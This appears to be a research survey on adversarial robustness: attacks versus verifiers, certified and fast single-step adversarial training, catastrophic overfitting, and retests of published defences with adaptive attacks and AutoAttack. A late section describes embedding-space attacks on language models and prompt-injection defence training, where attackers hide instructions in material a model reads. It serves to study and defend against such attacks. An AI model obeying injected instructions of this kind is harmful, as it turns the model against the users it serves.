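PGD with few restarts is a weak benchmark by later standards. In *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran AutoAttack and two versions of PGD that target each wrong label separately, with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts each. They passed the images that survived every attack to α,β-CROWN, a fast branch-and-bound verifier that runs on graphics processors, and called the ones it could not certify "hard instances".

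Their own method, BaB-Attack, searches the hard instances for errors. It needs to find only one error, so it goes deep into the search tree quickly, whereas a verifier has to rule out every branch and tends to build a wide, shallow tree. BaB-Attack fixes several units at once, keeps a sample of branches, favouring those with the most negative bounds, and uses an exact solver on the smaller problems that remain. It also collects near misses from PGD, frees the units on which they disagree, and searches again around each one. On MNIST model B, this local search raised the number of errors found from 6 to 31.

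The table gives accuracy on all 10,000 test images, calculated from the counts that Zhang and colleagues report. Models A to F had adversarial training, while G and H had certified training, which aims for a provable bound.

| Model | Radius | Clean | After gradient attacks and AutoAttack | After BaB-Attack | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, MNIST | 0.3 | 97.94% | 82.18% | 81.98% | 81.71% |
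| B, MNIST | 0.3 | 96.33% | 73.62% | 73.30% | 67.46% |
| C, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 65.63% | 48.99% | 48.96% | 47.48% |
| D, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 68.73% | 52.30% | 52.29% | 49.65% |
| E, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 74.18% | 53.49% | 53.43% | 44.35% |
| F, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 63.14% | 21.07% | 20.81% | 9.00% |
| G, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 60.86% | 50.15% | not needed | 50.15% |
| H, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 27.07% | 22.44% | not needed | 22.43% |

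BaB-Attack found 88 errors among 3,200 hard instances, which lowered accuracy by at most 0.32 percentage points on any model. Six other attacks, including a more computationally intensive version of AutoAttack, found far fewer. The small drop suggests that hundreds of targeted restarts come close to finding the true worst-case accuracy on these networks. The evidence is incomplete because the search, limited to an hour per image, left more than 3,000 images undecided. For model F, the true worst-case accuracy could be between 9.00% and 20.81%.

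### Certified training

Adversarial training reduces a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while certified training minimises an upper bound or an estimate close to such a bound. The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), computes a range of possible values for each unit from the ranges in the previous layer. It then trains on the loss obtained when the correct label has the lowest score in its range and every other label has the highest score in its range.

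The ranges are loose because they ignore how units depend on each other. If two units both copy a pixel that lies between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. IBP training keeps such ranges narrow by restricting the network heavily, which lowers clean accuracy.

Newer methods combine bounds with attacks. SABR, introduced in *Certified Training* (2022), runs PGD and then propagates a small box around the point it finds, instead of the whole ball. *TAPS* (2023) propagates intervals through the early layers and runs an attack on the rest. Neither training loss is a guaranteed upper bound, so robustness still has to be proved with a verifier after training. *Certified Training* compares three estimates with the exact worst case on 100 test images. The estimate from a 50-step PGD attack was always at or below the exact value, the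 IBP estimate was always at or above it, and SABR's estimate was generally closer than either.

*CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark that reimplements these methods in one library, gives all three accuracies for the same models.

| Dataset and radius | Training | Clean | Attack-measured | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | PGD | 99.47% | 98.97% | about 0% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 98.87% | 98.27% | 98.26% |
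| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 98.54% | 94.30% | 93.80% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TAPS | 49.96% | 35.69% | 35.25% |

For the certified models, the attack-measured and verified figures differ by at most half a point, so the attack was nearly exact. The zero for PGD training means that the verifier certified none of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds per image, which is not evidence that the model is vulnerable.

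Verification still limits this research. Two 2025 papers, *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* and *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, study the order in which a verifier explores its search tree. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) retrains networks with four certified training methods on CIFAR-10 at $2/255$ and checks them with CROWN, a fast incomplete verifier. It uses accuracy under attack as an upper bound on the accuracy a complete verifier could prove.

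### What the gap between attack and proof measures

The gap is the sum of two errors:

$$\underbrace{\text{attack-measured}-\text{verified}}_{\text{observed gap}}=\underbrace{(\text{attack-measured}-\text{true})}_{\text{errors the attack missed}}+\underbrace{(\text{true}-\text{verified})}_{\text{robust images without a proof}}.$$

If the gap between the lower and upper bounds on adversarial error is small, both bounds are accurate, but a large gap does not show which one is inaccurate. Tjeng and colleagues could establish only that the adversarial error of one MNIST network lay between 14.36% and 30.81%. They then set the smallest 80% of weights in its first layer and the smallest 25% in its second to zero, and the range shrank to between 15.03% and 18.26%. The verifier found slightly more errors, so the network had not become visibly more robust. The gap narrowed because the verifier timed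 out on 3% of images instead of 16%.

The close agreement on certified networks may not hold for other networks. A network with few unstable units is close to linear within each ball, which helps the verifier and probably helps PGD too. Gradient attacks are therefore likely to do well on networks that can be verified, though not always, as the 43% miss rate at $\varepsilon=0.4$ shows. Training only against attacks puts no comparable pressure on a network to be simple, and it may produce gradients that don't lead attacks to the network's errors.

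Larger networks are also harder to verify. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) explains that each split achieves less when many units are unstable, as in larger networks and those not trained for certification. Zhang and colleagues say that BaB-Attack is not meant for large vision models that current verifiers cannot handle. The 72.0% AutoAttack accuracy and the 41.78% verified accuracy reported for CIFAR-10 at $8/255$ belong to different networks, so the 30-point gap does not measure how many errors AutoAttack misses.

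## Training experiments with cheap attacks

On CIFAR-10, a network trained with a one-step attack can be nearly as robust to PGD as one trained with PGD. But in the same kind of run, the network can also lose all its robustness to PGD within a single pass through the data, while its accuracy against the one-step attack rises. One-step training with FGSM is attractive because it needs two gradient computations per batch, one for the attack and one for the update, whereas seven-step PGD needs eight.

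### Early signs that the attack was failing

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin and co-workers trained a model on FGSM images. It classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but between 86.2% and 88.7% of FGSM images. FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation carries information about the label, and the model had learned to use it. They called this label leaking. With a one-step attack that did not use the true label, accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 72.0% to 73.4% under attack. They recommended such attacks for measuring robustness.

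*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr et al., 2017) describes a more general problem. If a model family is expressive enough, training on FGSM images has at least two kinds of global minimum. The desired kind leaves no high-loss images near the original, while the "degenerate" kind leaves some that FGSM does not find.

To check whether training had made the model resistant to strong attacks or had only weakened the attack used in training, they gave the attack images to other models. Even models with no defence easily classified FGSM images computed on a single-step-trained model, so training had weakened the attack. The same thing happens with the one-dimensional loss $z-5z^2$ discussed earlier, where FGSM steps over the peak.

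### Random starts and step sizes

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revived single-step training by starting FGSM from a random point in the ball. They then take one signed step and clip the result to the ball. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at $8/255$ against PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

| Training attack | Clean | Under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
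| FGSM from the clean image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| FGSM from the clean image, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% | 7.9 |
| Random start, step $8/255$ | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
| Random start, step $10/255$ | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| Random start, step $16/255$ | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

All six runs used the same architecture, half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. Wong and colleagues say random-start FGSM is as effective as PGD training. It matches the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues published, but that earlier result came from a different architecture and a weaker test attack. PGD training with the faster techniques did 4.6 points better than the best single-step run. It also seems to have run for about a third more epochs, judging by the time per epoch, so longer training may explain some of the gap.

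On MNIST they used the exact verifier of Tjeng and colleagues to check for errors that an attack could miss. They trained one network with random-start FGSM and one with PGD, both at $\varepsilon=0.3$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the exact robust accuracy was 96.8% for the FGSM network and 96.7% for the PGD network, which confirmed that the FGSM network was robust at that radius. The verifier could not finish at $\varepsilon=0.3$, where accuracy under a PGD attack was 88.8% for the FGSM network and 89.9% for the PGD network.

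### Catastrophic overfitting in the training curves

The two runs with 0.0% in the table are cases of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero even on the training images, unlike in robust overfitting.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded a collapse in the robustness of a ResNet-18 trained with plain FGSM at $8/255$. Until about epoch 23, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so FGSM was a good substitute for PGD. Then accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so a developer who monitored only FGSM accuracy would have mistaken the collapse for a large improvement.

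The collapsed model is not even robust to smaller versions of the same attack. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) varied the FGSM step size on a collapsed model trained at $8/255$. Accuracy stayed high at $6/255$ but dropped sharply at $2/255$. The model had learned to classify images with perturbations near the training size, but still made errors on smaller ones.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 100 batches to examine the collapse more closely. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights remained robust throughout. Pan then interpolated linearly from this average to the collapsed weights, recomputing the attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual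 level along the whole path, but the model lost 69% to 77% of its robust accuracy.

This is a direct measurement of the weakness of minimising a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Weak iterative attacks also miss the failure. After the collapse, Pan's model appeared to be 86% accurate under three PGD steps of $2/255$.

### Local linearity and its collapse

FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the gradient points in the same direction everywhere in the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how nearly this holds with the gradient alignment,

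$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_xL(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big],$$

where $\eta$ is a random point in the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$. The cosine ignores the length of the gradient, so a linear two-class model, for which FGSM is exact, has an alignment of 1. The measure tests whether the direction is right and says nothing about whether the linear formula predicts the right loss.

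In the ResNet-18 run, the alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 in the same epoch that accuracy under PGD fell. The FGSM and PGD perturbations also stopped pointing in similar directions. At the start of training, the alignment was about 0.85. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that, for a single-layer convolutional network with random weights, the alignment is at least 0.5 at any radius in the limit of many filters and image patches. FGSM therefore works well on the model at the start of FGSM training, but the training can change the model so that FGSM no longer does.

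They reproduced the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters, trained at $10/255$. Around epoch 6, one filter turned into a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine noise. When they set this filter to zero, the alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse.

The effect of noise is easy to calculate for a single filter. Suppose it feeds ReLU units with equal outgoing weights, one for each patch of the image. Let $A$ be the set of units that are on for the clean image and $B$ the set that are on for the noisy one. The alignment is then

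$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{\sqrt{|A|\,|B|}}.$$

If 4 units are on for the clean image, and noise keeps them on and switches on another 45, the alignment is $4/\sqrt{4\times49}\approx0.29$. The Laplace filter had this effect because its output was mostly negative on clean images and noise pushed nearly half of the values above zero. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

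These measurements limit what we can conclude about training from the first-order theorems. The theorems apply to a fixed model as the radius shrinks, whereas training changes the model at a fixed radius. At every stage there may be some radius below which FGSM is nearly optimal, but that radius can fall far below $8/255$ as the parameters change. The earlier bound on FGSM's shortfall depends on the curvature, which the FGSM loss does nothing to limit. At $6/255$ and below on CIFAR-10, single-step and multi-step training performed almost equally well, so the approximation can remain accurate throughout training when the radius is small enough.

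Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty proportional to one minus the gradient alignment. The table lists the radii at which the training methods worked on CIFAR-10 without early stopping.

| Training | Outcome as the radius grows |
|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | Works up to $6/255$ |
| FGSM with a random start | Works up to $9/255$, 0% under PGD at $10/255$ |
| FGSM with GradAlign | No collapse at any radius tested, up to $32/255$ |

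The penalty prevented collapse during runs of 200 epochs, but it requires differentiating through a gradient, which made training about three times as slow as plain FGSM. Two-step PGD collapsed at larger radii as well, so a second step only postpones the problem. The ImageNet results were less consistent. Plain FGSM did not collapse at $2/255$, $4/255$ or $6/255$, but the random-start version collapsed after three epochs at $6/255$. This comparison was not repeated over several seeds because of the computation required, so it is weak evidence that random starts are harmful there.

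### Later remedies under one protocol

Papers on single-step training often differ in network, schedule and data, so their published accuracies are hard to compare. For *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty methods and trained each for 100 epochs without extra data. For each method, they kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy on held-out images. The table gives averages over three runs of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at $8/255$.

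| Method | Time (seconds) | Clean | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 1,996 | 69.2% | 42.5% | 37.3% |
| FGSM with a random start | 1,902 | 77.7% | 48.3% | 43.1% |
| N-FGSM | 1,941 | 78.6% | 53.1% | 47.8% |
| GradAlign | 5,612 | 79.4% | 52.9% | 48.0% |
| ELLE | 2,943 | 77.8% | 47.2% | 32.5% |
| LIET | 2,605 | 80.7% | 56.0% | 50.0% |
| NuAT | 2,937 | 81.0% | 54.6% | 50.1% |
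| PGD with weight averaging | 7,027 | 82.4% | 54.2% | 50.5% |

*Make Some Noise* (de Jorge and co-workers, 2022) introduces N-FGSM, which treats noise as data augmentation. The method draws noise from a range that can be wider than the attack radius and does not clip the result back to the ball. N-FGSM nearly matches GradAlign's results in about a third of the time. ELLE penalises departures from local linearity with less computation than GradAlign. LIET removes label information during training, a step related to the label leaking that Kurakin and co-workers found. NuAT penalises differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images.

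The best single-step methods come within half a percentage point of PGD training's accuracy under AutoAttack, with less than half the compute. Pan and Yao also report 44.3% for PGD training without weight averaging, but the averaged version is the fairer comparison. PGD tests overstate the robustness of single-step methods relative to PGD training. LIET beats PGD training by 1.8 points under 50-step PGD but trails it by half a point under AutoAttack.

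ELLE's average AutoAttack accuracy obscures how much its three runs differed. The standard deviation was 25.3 points, which fits two runs near 47% and one failed run near 3%. Average accuracy under 50-step PGD was still 47.2%, so PGD missed most of the loss in robustness. Checkpoint selection also used PGD, so it could not screen out such a model.

Good results on CIFAR-10 do not always carry over to other datasets. On CIFAR-100, NuAT's accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 14.4%, while averaged PGD training reached 26.9%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, GradAlign took longer than PGD training and reached 17.9%, compared with 19.8% for PGD training. The benchmark tested only a radius of $8/255$, so it does not show which of the newer methods would still work at larger radii.

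*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) keeps a single step without noise but replaces the sign rule with a step based on an $\ell_p$ norm. For finite $p$, the best step changes pixels with small gradients less than those with large ones. Under the benchmark's protocol, the method reached 46.8% accuracy against AutoAttack, used 1.02 times as much compute as plain FGSM, and did not collapse on any seed.

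Teymourian and colleagues adapt the step size to the curvature. Let $p$ now be the vector of gradient signs, $g$ the gradient at the starting point and $g'$ the gradient after a trial step of size $\alpha_0$ along $p$. If the loss is quadratic along this line and its slope is falling, the peak is at

$$\alpha^*=\frac{\alpha_0}{1-p^\top g'/\|g\|_1}.$$

For the loss $z-5z^2$, the slope is 1 at the image and 0.5 after a trial step of 0.05. The formula gives $0.05/0.5=0.1$, which is where the loss peaks. SORA needs little extra computation to get $g'$, because the outer update already computes most of it. It uses a running average from earlier batches to set the next step, then draws each pixel's step at random between zero and $\alpha^*$.

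On CIFAR-10, SORA used its maximum step size almost throughout, so that dataset hardly tests the adaptive rule. On PathMNIST, a harder test made up of medical images, SORA reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.9% for N-FGSM and 0.4% for plain FGSM. Teymourian and colleagues also searched for better settings for the older methods, but found none that worked on PathMNIST without doing much worse on other datasets such as CIFAR-10.

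Pan combined penalties on the difference between clean and attacked outputs with a safeguard that resets the weights to their running average if held-out PGD accuracy falls more than eight points below its best value. Four CIFAR-10 runs averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, level with PGD training, using about half the computation. Only one of the four needed a reset, whereas half the runs without the safeguard collapsed. Pan acknowledges that four successes are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

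### Explanations tested by intervention

Many quantities change at the moment of collapse, so correlation with the collapse is weak evidence that any one of them caused it. Several experiments changed the suspected cause directly.

| Suspected cause | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training perturbations lie only at corners of the ball | Andriushchenko and Flammarion moved every PGD perturbation to a corner | 50.6% under PGD, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training |
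| Perturbations are too long for the linear approximation | They cut the plain FGSM step from $8/255$ to $7/255$ | 45.4%, up from 36.4%, with early stopping |
| The loss stops being locally linear | They penalised misaligned gradients | No collapse on CIFAR-10 |
| The step size does not adapt to curvature | Teymourian and colleagues removed SORA's step selection on PathMNIST | PGD accuracy fell from 45.6% to 17.2% |
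| The weights drift where the training loss is flat | Pan reset one run to its average weights at epoch 18 | 50.0% under AutoAttack in a run that otherwise collapsed |

The corner experiment refutes Wong and colleagues' explanation that the random start helps because training examples must cover the whole ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed instead that it helps by shortening the perturbation. With a random start, a step of $1.25\varepsilon$ and clipping, the perturbation's root mean square size per pixel is about $0.89\varepsilon$, or $7/255$ at the standard radius. Plain FGSM with a step of $7/255$ did almost exactly as well as the random-start version, which reached 45.6%.

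Short perturbations can't be the whole explanation, because N-FGSM succeeds with longer ones. If the noise is uniform on $[-k,k]$ and independent of the gradient's sign, a step of $\varepsilon$ gives a perturbation with root mean square size $\sqrt{\varepsilon^2+k^2/3}$, which always exceeds $\varepsilon$. Local linearity explains both results better. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) compared noise, Cutout, Mixup and CutMix, and found that noise increased local linearity while the other three had no effect on it.

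The order of events also supports this account. In a run that Teymourian and colleagues followed batch by batch, the gradients began to lose their alignment around batch 3775, and the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated around batch 3825. Pan saw the training attack drift away from the PGD direction for 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. It is less clear what first causes the loss of linearity. Keeping the gradients aligned with GradAlign was enough to prevent collapse in the settings tested, but a penalty can prevent a failure without acting on its original cause.

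Teymourian and colleagues attribute much of the problem to a lack of variety in the perturbations, but SORA's ablation weakens this part of their explanation. Removing the random sampling of step sizes lowered PGD accuracy by only 0.2 points, and choosing the step size according to curvature mattered far more. Pan's reset fails for plain FGSM because the average weights drift along with the current ones.

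*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, as an early symptom of the collapse, the attack lowers the loss on a few training images. Penalising such images prevented collapse in its experiments, but the method, AAER, reached only 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack in the PathMNIST comparison. Two other papers try to explain the collapse by what the model learns. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the FGSM perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that controls the model's output. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares checkpoints and finds that features shared between classes almost vanish after the collapse, but this comparison can't show whether losing those features is a cause of the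 collapse or a consequence.

### Embedding attacks on language models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a vector called an embedding. An attacker who writes text must choose tokens from a finite vocabulary, so they cannot take a small step along a gradient. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) explains that searching for strong text attacks takes too much computation to repeat throughout training. Continuous adversarial training perturbs the embeddings instead, usually with PGD inside a small ball. The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation that makes a harmful response most likely, and the outer update makes that response less likely.

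*SecPO* (2026) tests this substitution in a defence against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes. The experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one response over another. It kept the preference data and the defender's objective fixed and varied where the embedding perturbation was placed and how much computation the attack used. Across six configurations of the embedding attack, between 2.2% and 7.0% of injections succeeded on the SEP test. Training on a fixed set of text attacks did better than all six, with 1.8% succeeding.

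That comparison is clean but covers one model and one kind of attack. *SecPO*'s main method searches for new text injections during training. After about 30 training steps, the search rarely found one that worked, while the model trained on fixed text remained easier to attack. As with FGSM, a failed search does not by itself prove that the model has become robust.

The embedding perturbations used in training and the text attacks overlap only partly. A ball around a prompt's embeddings contains many vectors that match no token, so the model may be trained on inputs that nobody can type. A text attacker can replace a word with one whose embedding lies far outside the ball. Adding or rephrasing text can also change the number of tokens, which perturbing the existing embeddings cannot do. The highest loss in the ball is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the highest loss over text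 attacks, even if PGD finds it exactly.

Training on embedding perturbations can still help a model resist text attacks. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites theoretical work on why this happens, and describes a result by Fu and co-workers in which training on adversarial suffixes of one length protected against suffixes quadratically longer. *MixAT* (2025) adds some text attacks to embedding-based training, with a running time comparable to training on embeddings alone. These attacks include some inputs outside the embedding ball, but only a sample of what an attacker could write.

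## Published defences retested with adaptive attacks

Most retests use an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the particular defence, including a loss, a search and a treatment of any randomness chosen to suit it. Retests have broken more than twenty published defences, some completely, whereas PGD adversarial training has usually lost only a few percentage points of accuracy. If a retest lowers a defence's accuracy from 50% to 20% under the same perturbation limit, the first attack failed to find adversarial examples that existed for at least 30% of the images.

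### Gradient masking and its symptoms

Gradient masking occurs when harmful perturbations still exist but a model's gradients no longer point to them. Suppose the loss at displacement $z$ is $z$ rounded down to the nearest 0.001. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so PGD never moves, even though the loss rises by about 0.2 across a radius of 0.2.

Networks can learn to mask their gradients, as they do in catastrophic overfitting. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) studied defences that mask gradients by design. Some contain a step that has no derivative or is numerically unstable, so the computed gradient is missing or wrong. Others are random, so the gradient changes from one run to the next. A few pass the image through a long chain of computations in which the gradient vanishes or explodes.

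Athalye and colleagues list several symptoms:

- A one-step attack finds more errors than an iterative one.
- An attacker without access to the gradients does better than one with full access.
- Random sampling finds errors where gradient attacks find none.
- Accuracy stays above zero even when the attacker may change the image without limit.

Each symptom means that a stronger attacker did worse than a weaker one it could have imitated, so its search must have failed. Their absence is weaker evidence against masking, because the list may not cover every case.

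One defence, which combined several networks through an error-correcting code, reported nearly 40% accuracy at $\varepsilon=0.5$. At that radius an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no model can classify more than about a tenth of a balanced ten-class test set correctly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, traced the overestimate to an unstable series of logarithms in the defence. When they removed the logarithms and used a stronger search for adversarial examples, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=0.031$ (about $8/255$) fell from the reported 57% to under 5%.

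The same symptom still appears in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of adversarial machine learning in voting. One network remained 16% accurate under an iterative attack on cross-entropy, even though the attacker could change every pixel across its whole range.

### The nine defences from ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues took their cases from the papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose the nine that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model but offered no proof. One of the nine proposed a way to detect adversarial examples and was not intended as a defence.

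Seven of the nine defences relied on masked gradients. The retest broke six of these completely and partly broke the seventh, Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with a similar one from a generative model before classifying it. The attack against Defense-GAN succeeded on 45% of images. The table shows five defences for which both figures are available.

| Defence | Dataset | Reported accuracy under attack | After the retest |
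|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| Strongest input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Cascade adversarial training, $\varepsilon=0.015$ | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, so the encoding has no useful derivative. Its developers designed a special attack for it and used that attack for both training and testing. Their own results already contained a sign that the attack was weak, because adversarial images computed on a different model lowered accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack lowered it only to 80%. The retest replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients.

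The final 30% is lower than the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for ordinary PGD training at the same radius. The encoding weakened the inner maximisation during training, so the network never learned to resist the perturbations that this weaker attack missed.

PGD training and cascade adversarial training, which reuses adversarial images from an earlier model, were the two defences that did not mask gradients. Athalye and colleagues could not push the accuracy of either below what had been claimed. They point out that ordinary gradient attacks find errors on PGD-trained networks, and that Mądry and colleagues had already run all the checks for masking. But a model with useful gradients is not necessarily robust. At $\varepsilon=0.015$, accuracy under attack was 15% with cascade training and over 70% with PGD training.

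Sinha and colleagues' penalised training method, WRM, also appeared at the conference. Athalye and colleagues left it out because it had a provable guarantee, so their study does not show that WRM withstands adaptive attacks. The guarantee relies on a large movement penalty, which corresponds to a small or moderate attack budget, so empirical tests at larger budgets would still have been informative.

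### Thirteen defences with better evaluations

By 2020 most new defence papers included an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen defences from leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and reduced the performance of every one below what its paper had claimed. In their case studies they identify three papers with no adaptive evaluation, although their abstract describes all thirteen as attempting one.

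The researchers who retested the defences contacted the developers of every one, and all who replied accepted that the attacks worked. The retests needed no new techniques and were usually simpler than the original attacks. The following four image classifiers failed for different reasons.

| What went wrong in the original attack | Defence on CIFAR-10 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative gradients | k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
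| Wrong loss | Class detectors trained on adversarial images | 55% | 37% |
| Too few steps and restarts | Ensemble trained for diversity, $\varepsilon=0.01$ | 48.4% | 0% |
| Randomness not averaged over | ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |

**Uninformative gradients.** k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are kept, so the loss has many small jumps, and the gradient describes it only between them. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over a neighbourhood of each image to recover the loss's wider trend, and their attack made almost every correct prediction wrong. Adversarial training alone gives the same type of network over 40% accuracy under attack, so adding k-Winners-Take-All removed nearly all the benefit of that training.

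The original attack on the second defence used the wrong loss. This defence trains one detector for each class, predicts the class with the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is too low. The attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes, but it could do this by raising every score equally, which leaves the prediction unchanged. Even maximising that loss exactly might therefore find no error, as with cross-entropy. Targeting each wrong class separately, and comparing its score with the others, lowered accuracy by 18 points.

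**Too few steps and restarts.** The developers of the diverse ensemble had run PGD for ten steps. The retest shows how accuracy fell as the search improved:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, repeated three times | 7% |
| A different attack on the survivors | 5% |
| That attack repeated | 0% |

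Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no difference, which suggested that it had converged. The other attack still found errors on every remaining image by starting from a distant misclassified image and moving along the decision boundary towards the original. A plateau in PGD's results therefore shows only that more steps of the same search won't help.

ME-Net randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Its developers repeated their attack from several starting points, but computed each gradient from a single random deletion. The retest averaged over 40 deletions at every step, which gave a more reliable attack direction. Accuracy under this attack was 32%, lower than adversarial training achieves without ME-Net. Another randomised defence, which blends each input with other images, had 57% accuracy in its own adaptive test and 43.9% in the retest, compared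 with 42.5% for the underlying network without blending.

Randomness also makes an error rate harder to define. Tramèr and colleagues found that one generative classifier misclassified unperturbed images 5% to 10% of the time when they submitted the same images repeatedly. An attacker could resubmit an image until the model got it wrong.

### Perturbations outside the trained set

A network can also fail because the attacker uses perturbations outside the set used in training, even if the inner maximisation over that set was accurate. On CIFAR-10, for example, neither the $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.5 nor the usual $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $8/255$ contains the other. An $\ell_2$ attacker can change one colour value by 0.5, about 16 times the $\ell_\infty$ limit, while an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can make a change of $\ell_2$ length 1.74 by altering every value by $8/255$.

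Athalye and colleagues note that training only on $\ell_\infty$ examples gives limited robustness under other distance measures. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) likewise describes adversarial training as still robust in practice, but says this robustness does not transfer across threat models. The two retest studies do not measure this weakness, because they test each defence under the threat model its developers chose.

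### How AutoAttack works

Designing a new attack for every defence takes time and skill. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack as a minimum test that needs no tuning. It combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD on a second loss, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
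- Square Attack, which searches at random and uses only the model's scores.

Auto-PGD replaces PGD's fixed step size with one that shrinks as the attack progresses. It starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$ to explore the ball and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far. This prevents the attack from alternating endlessly around a peak, which can happen with fixed signed steps.

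The second loss addresses a weakness of cross-entropy. If the true label has a score of 5 and the other two labels have 4 and 1, cross-entropy has a useful gradient. Multiply all the scores by 100 and the predictions stay the same, but the true label's probability rounds to 1 and the gradient all but vanishes. Croce and Hein therefore use the difference of logits ratio,

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{s_y-\max_{j\ne y}s_j}{s_{(1)}-s_{(3)}},$$

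where $s_{(1)}$ and $s_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example it is $-1/4$ before and after the multiplication. It becomes positive only when the prediction is wrong. (The version aimed at particular labels has a slightly different denominator.)

On the 43 networks trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness, the choice of loss mattered more than the step rule. Average accuracy was 54.8% under the best standard version of PGD with cross-entropy and 54.0% under Auto-PGD with the same loss. Switching Auto-PGD to the DLR loss lowered it to 48.5%.

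### What AutoAttack found

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models with AutoAttack. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one model, and for that one it came within 0.03 points of a result that had taken 180 restarts. The reduction exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For an ImageNet network with a clean accuracy of 63.4%, robust accuracy at $\varepsilon=4/255$ fell from a reported 33.4% to 27.6%.

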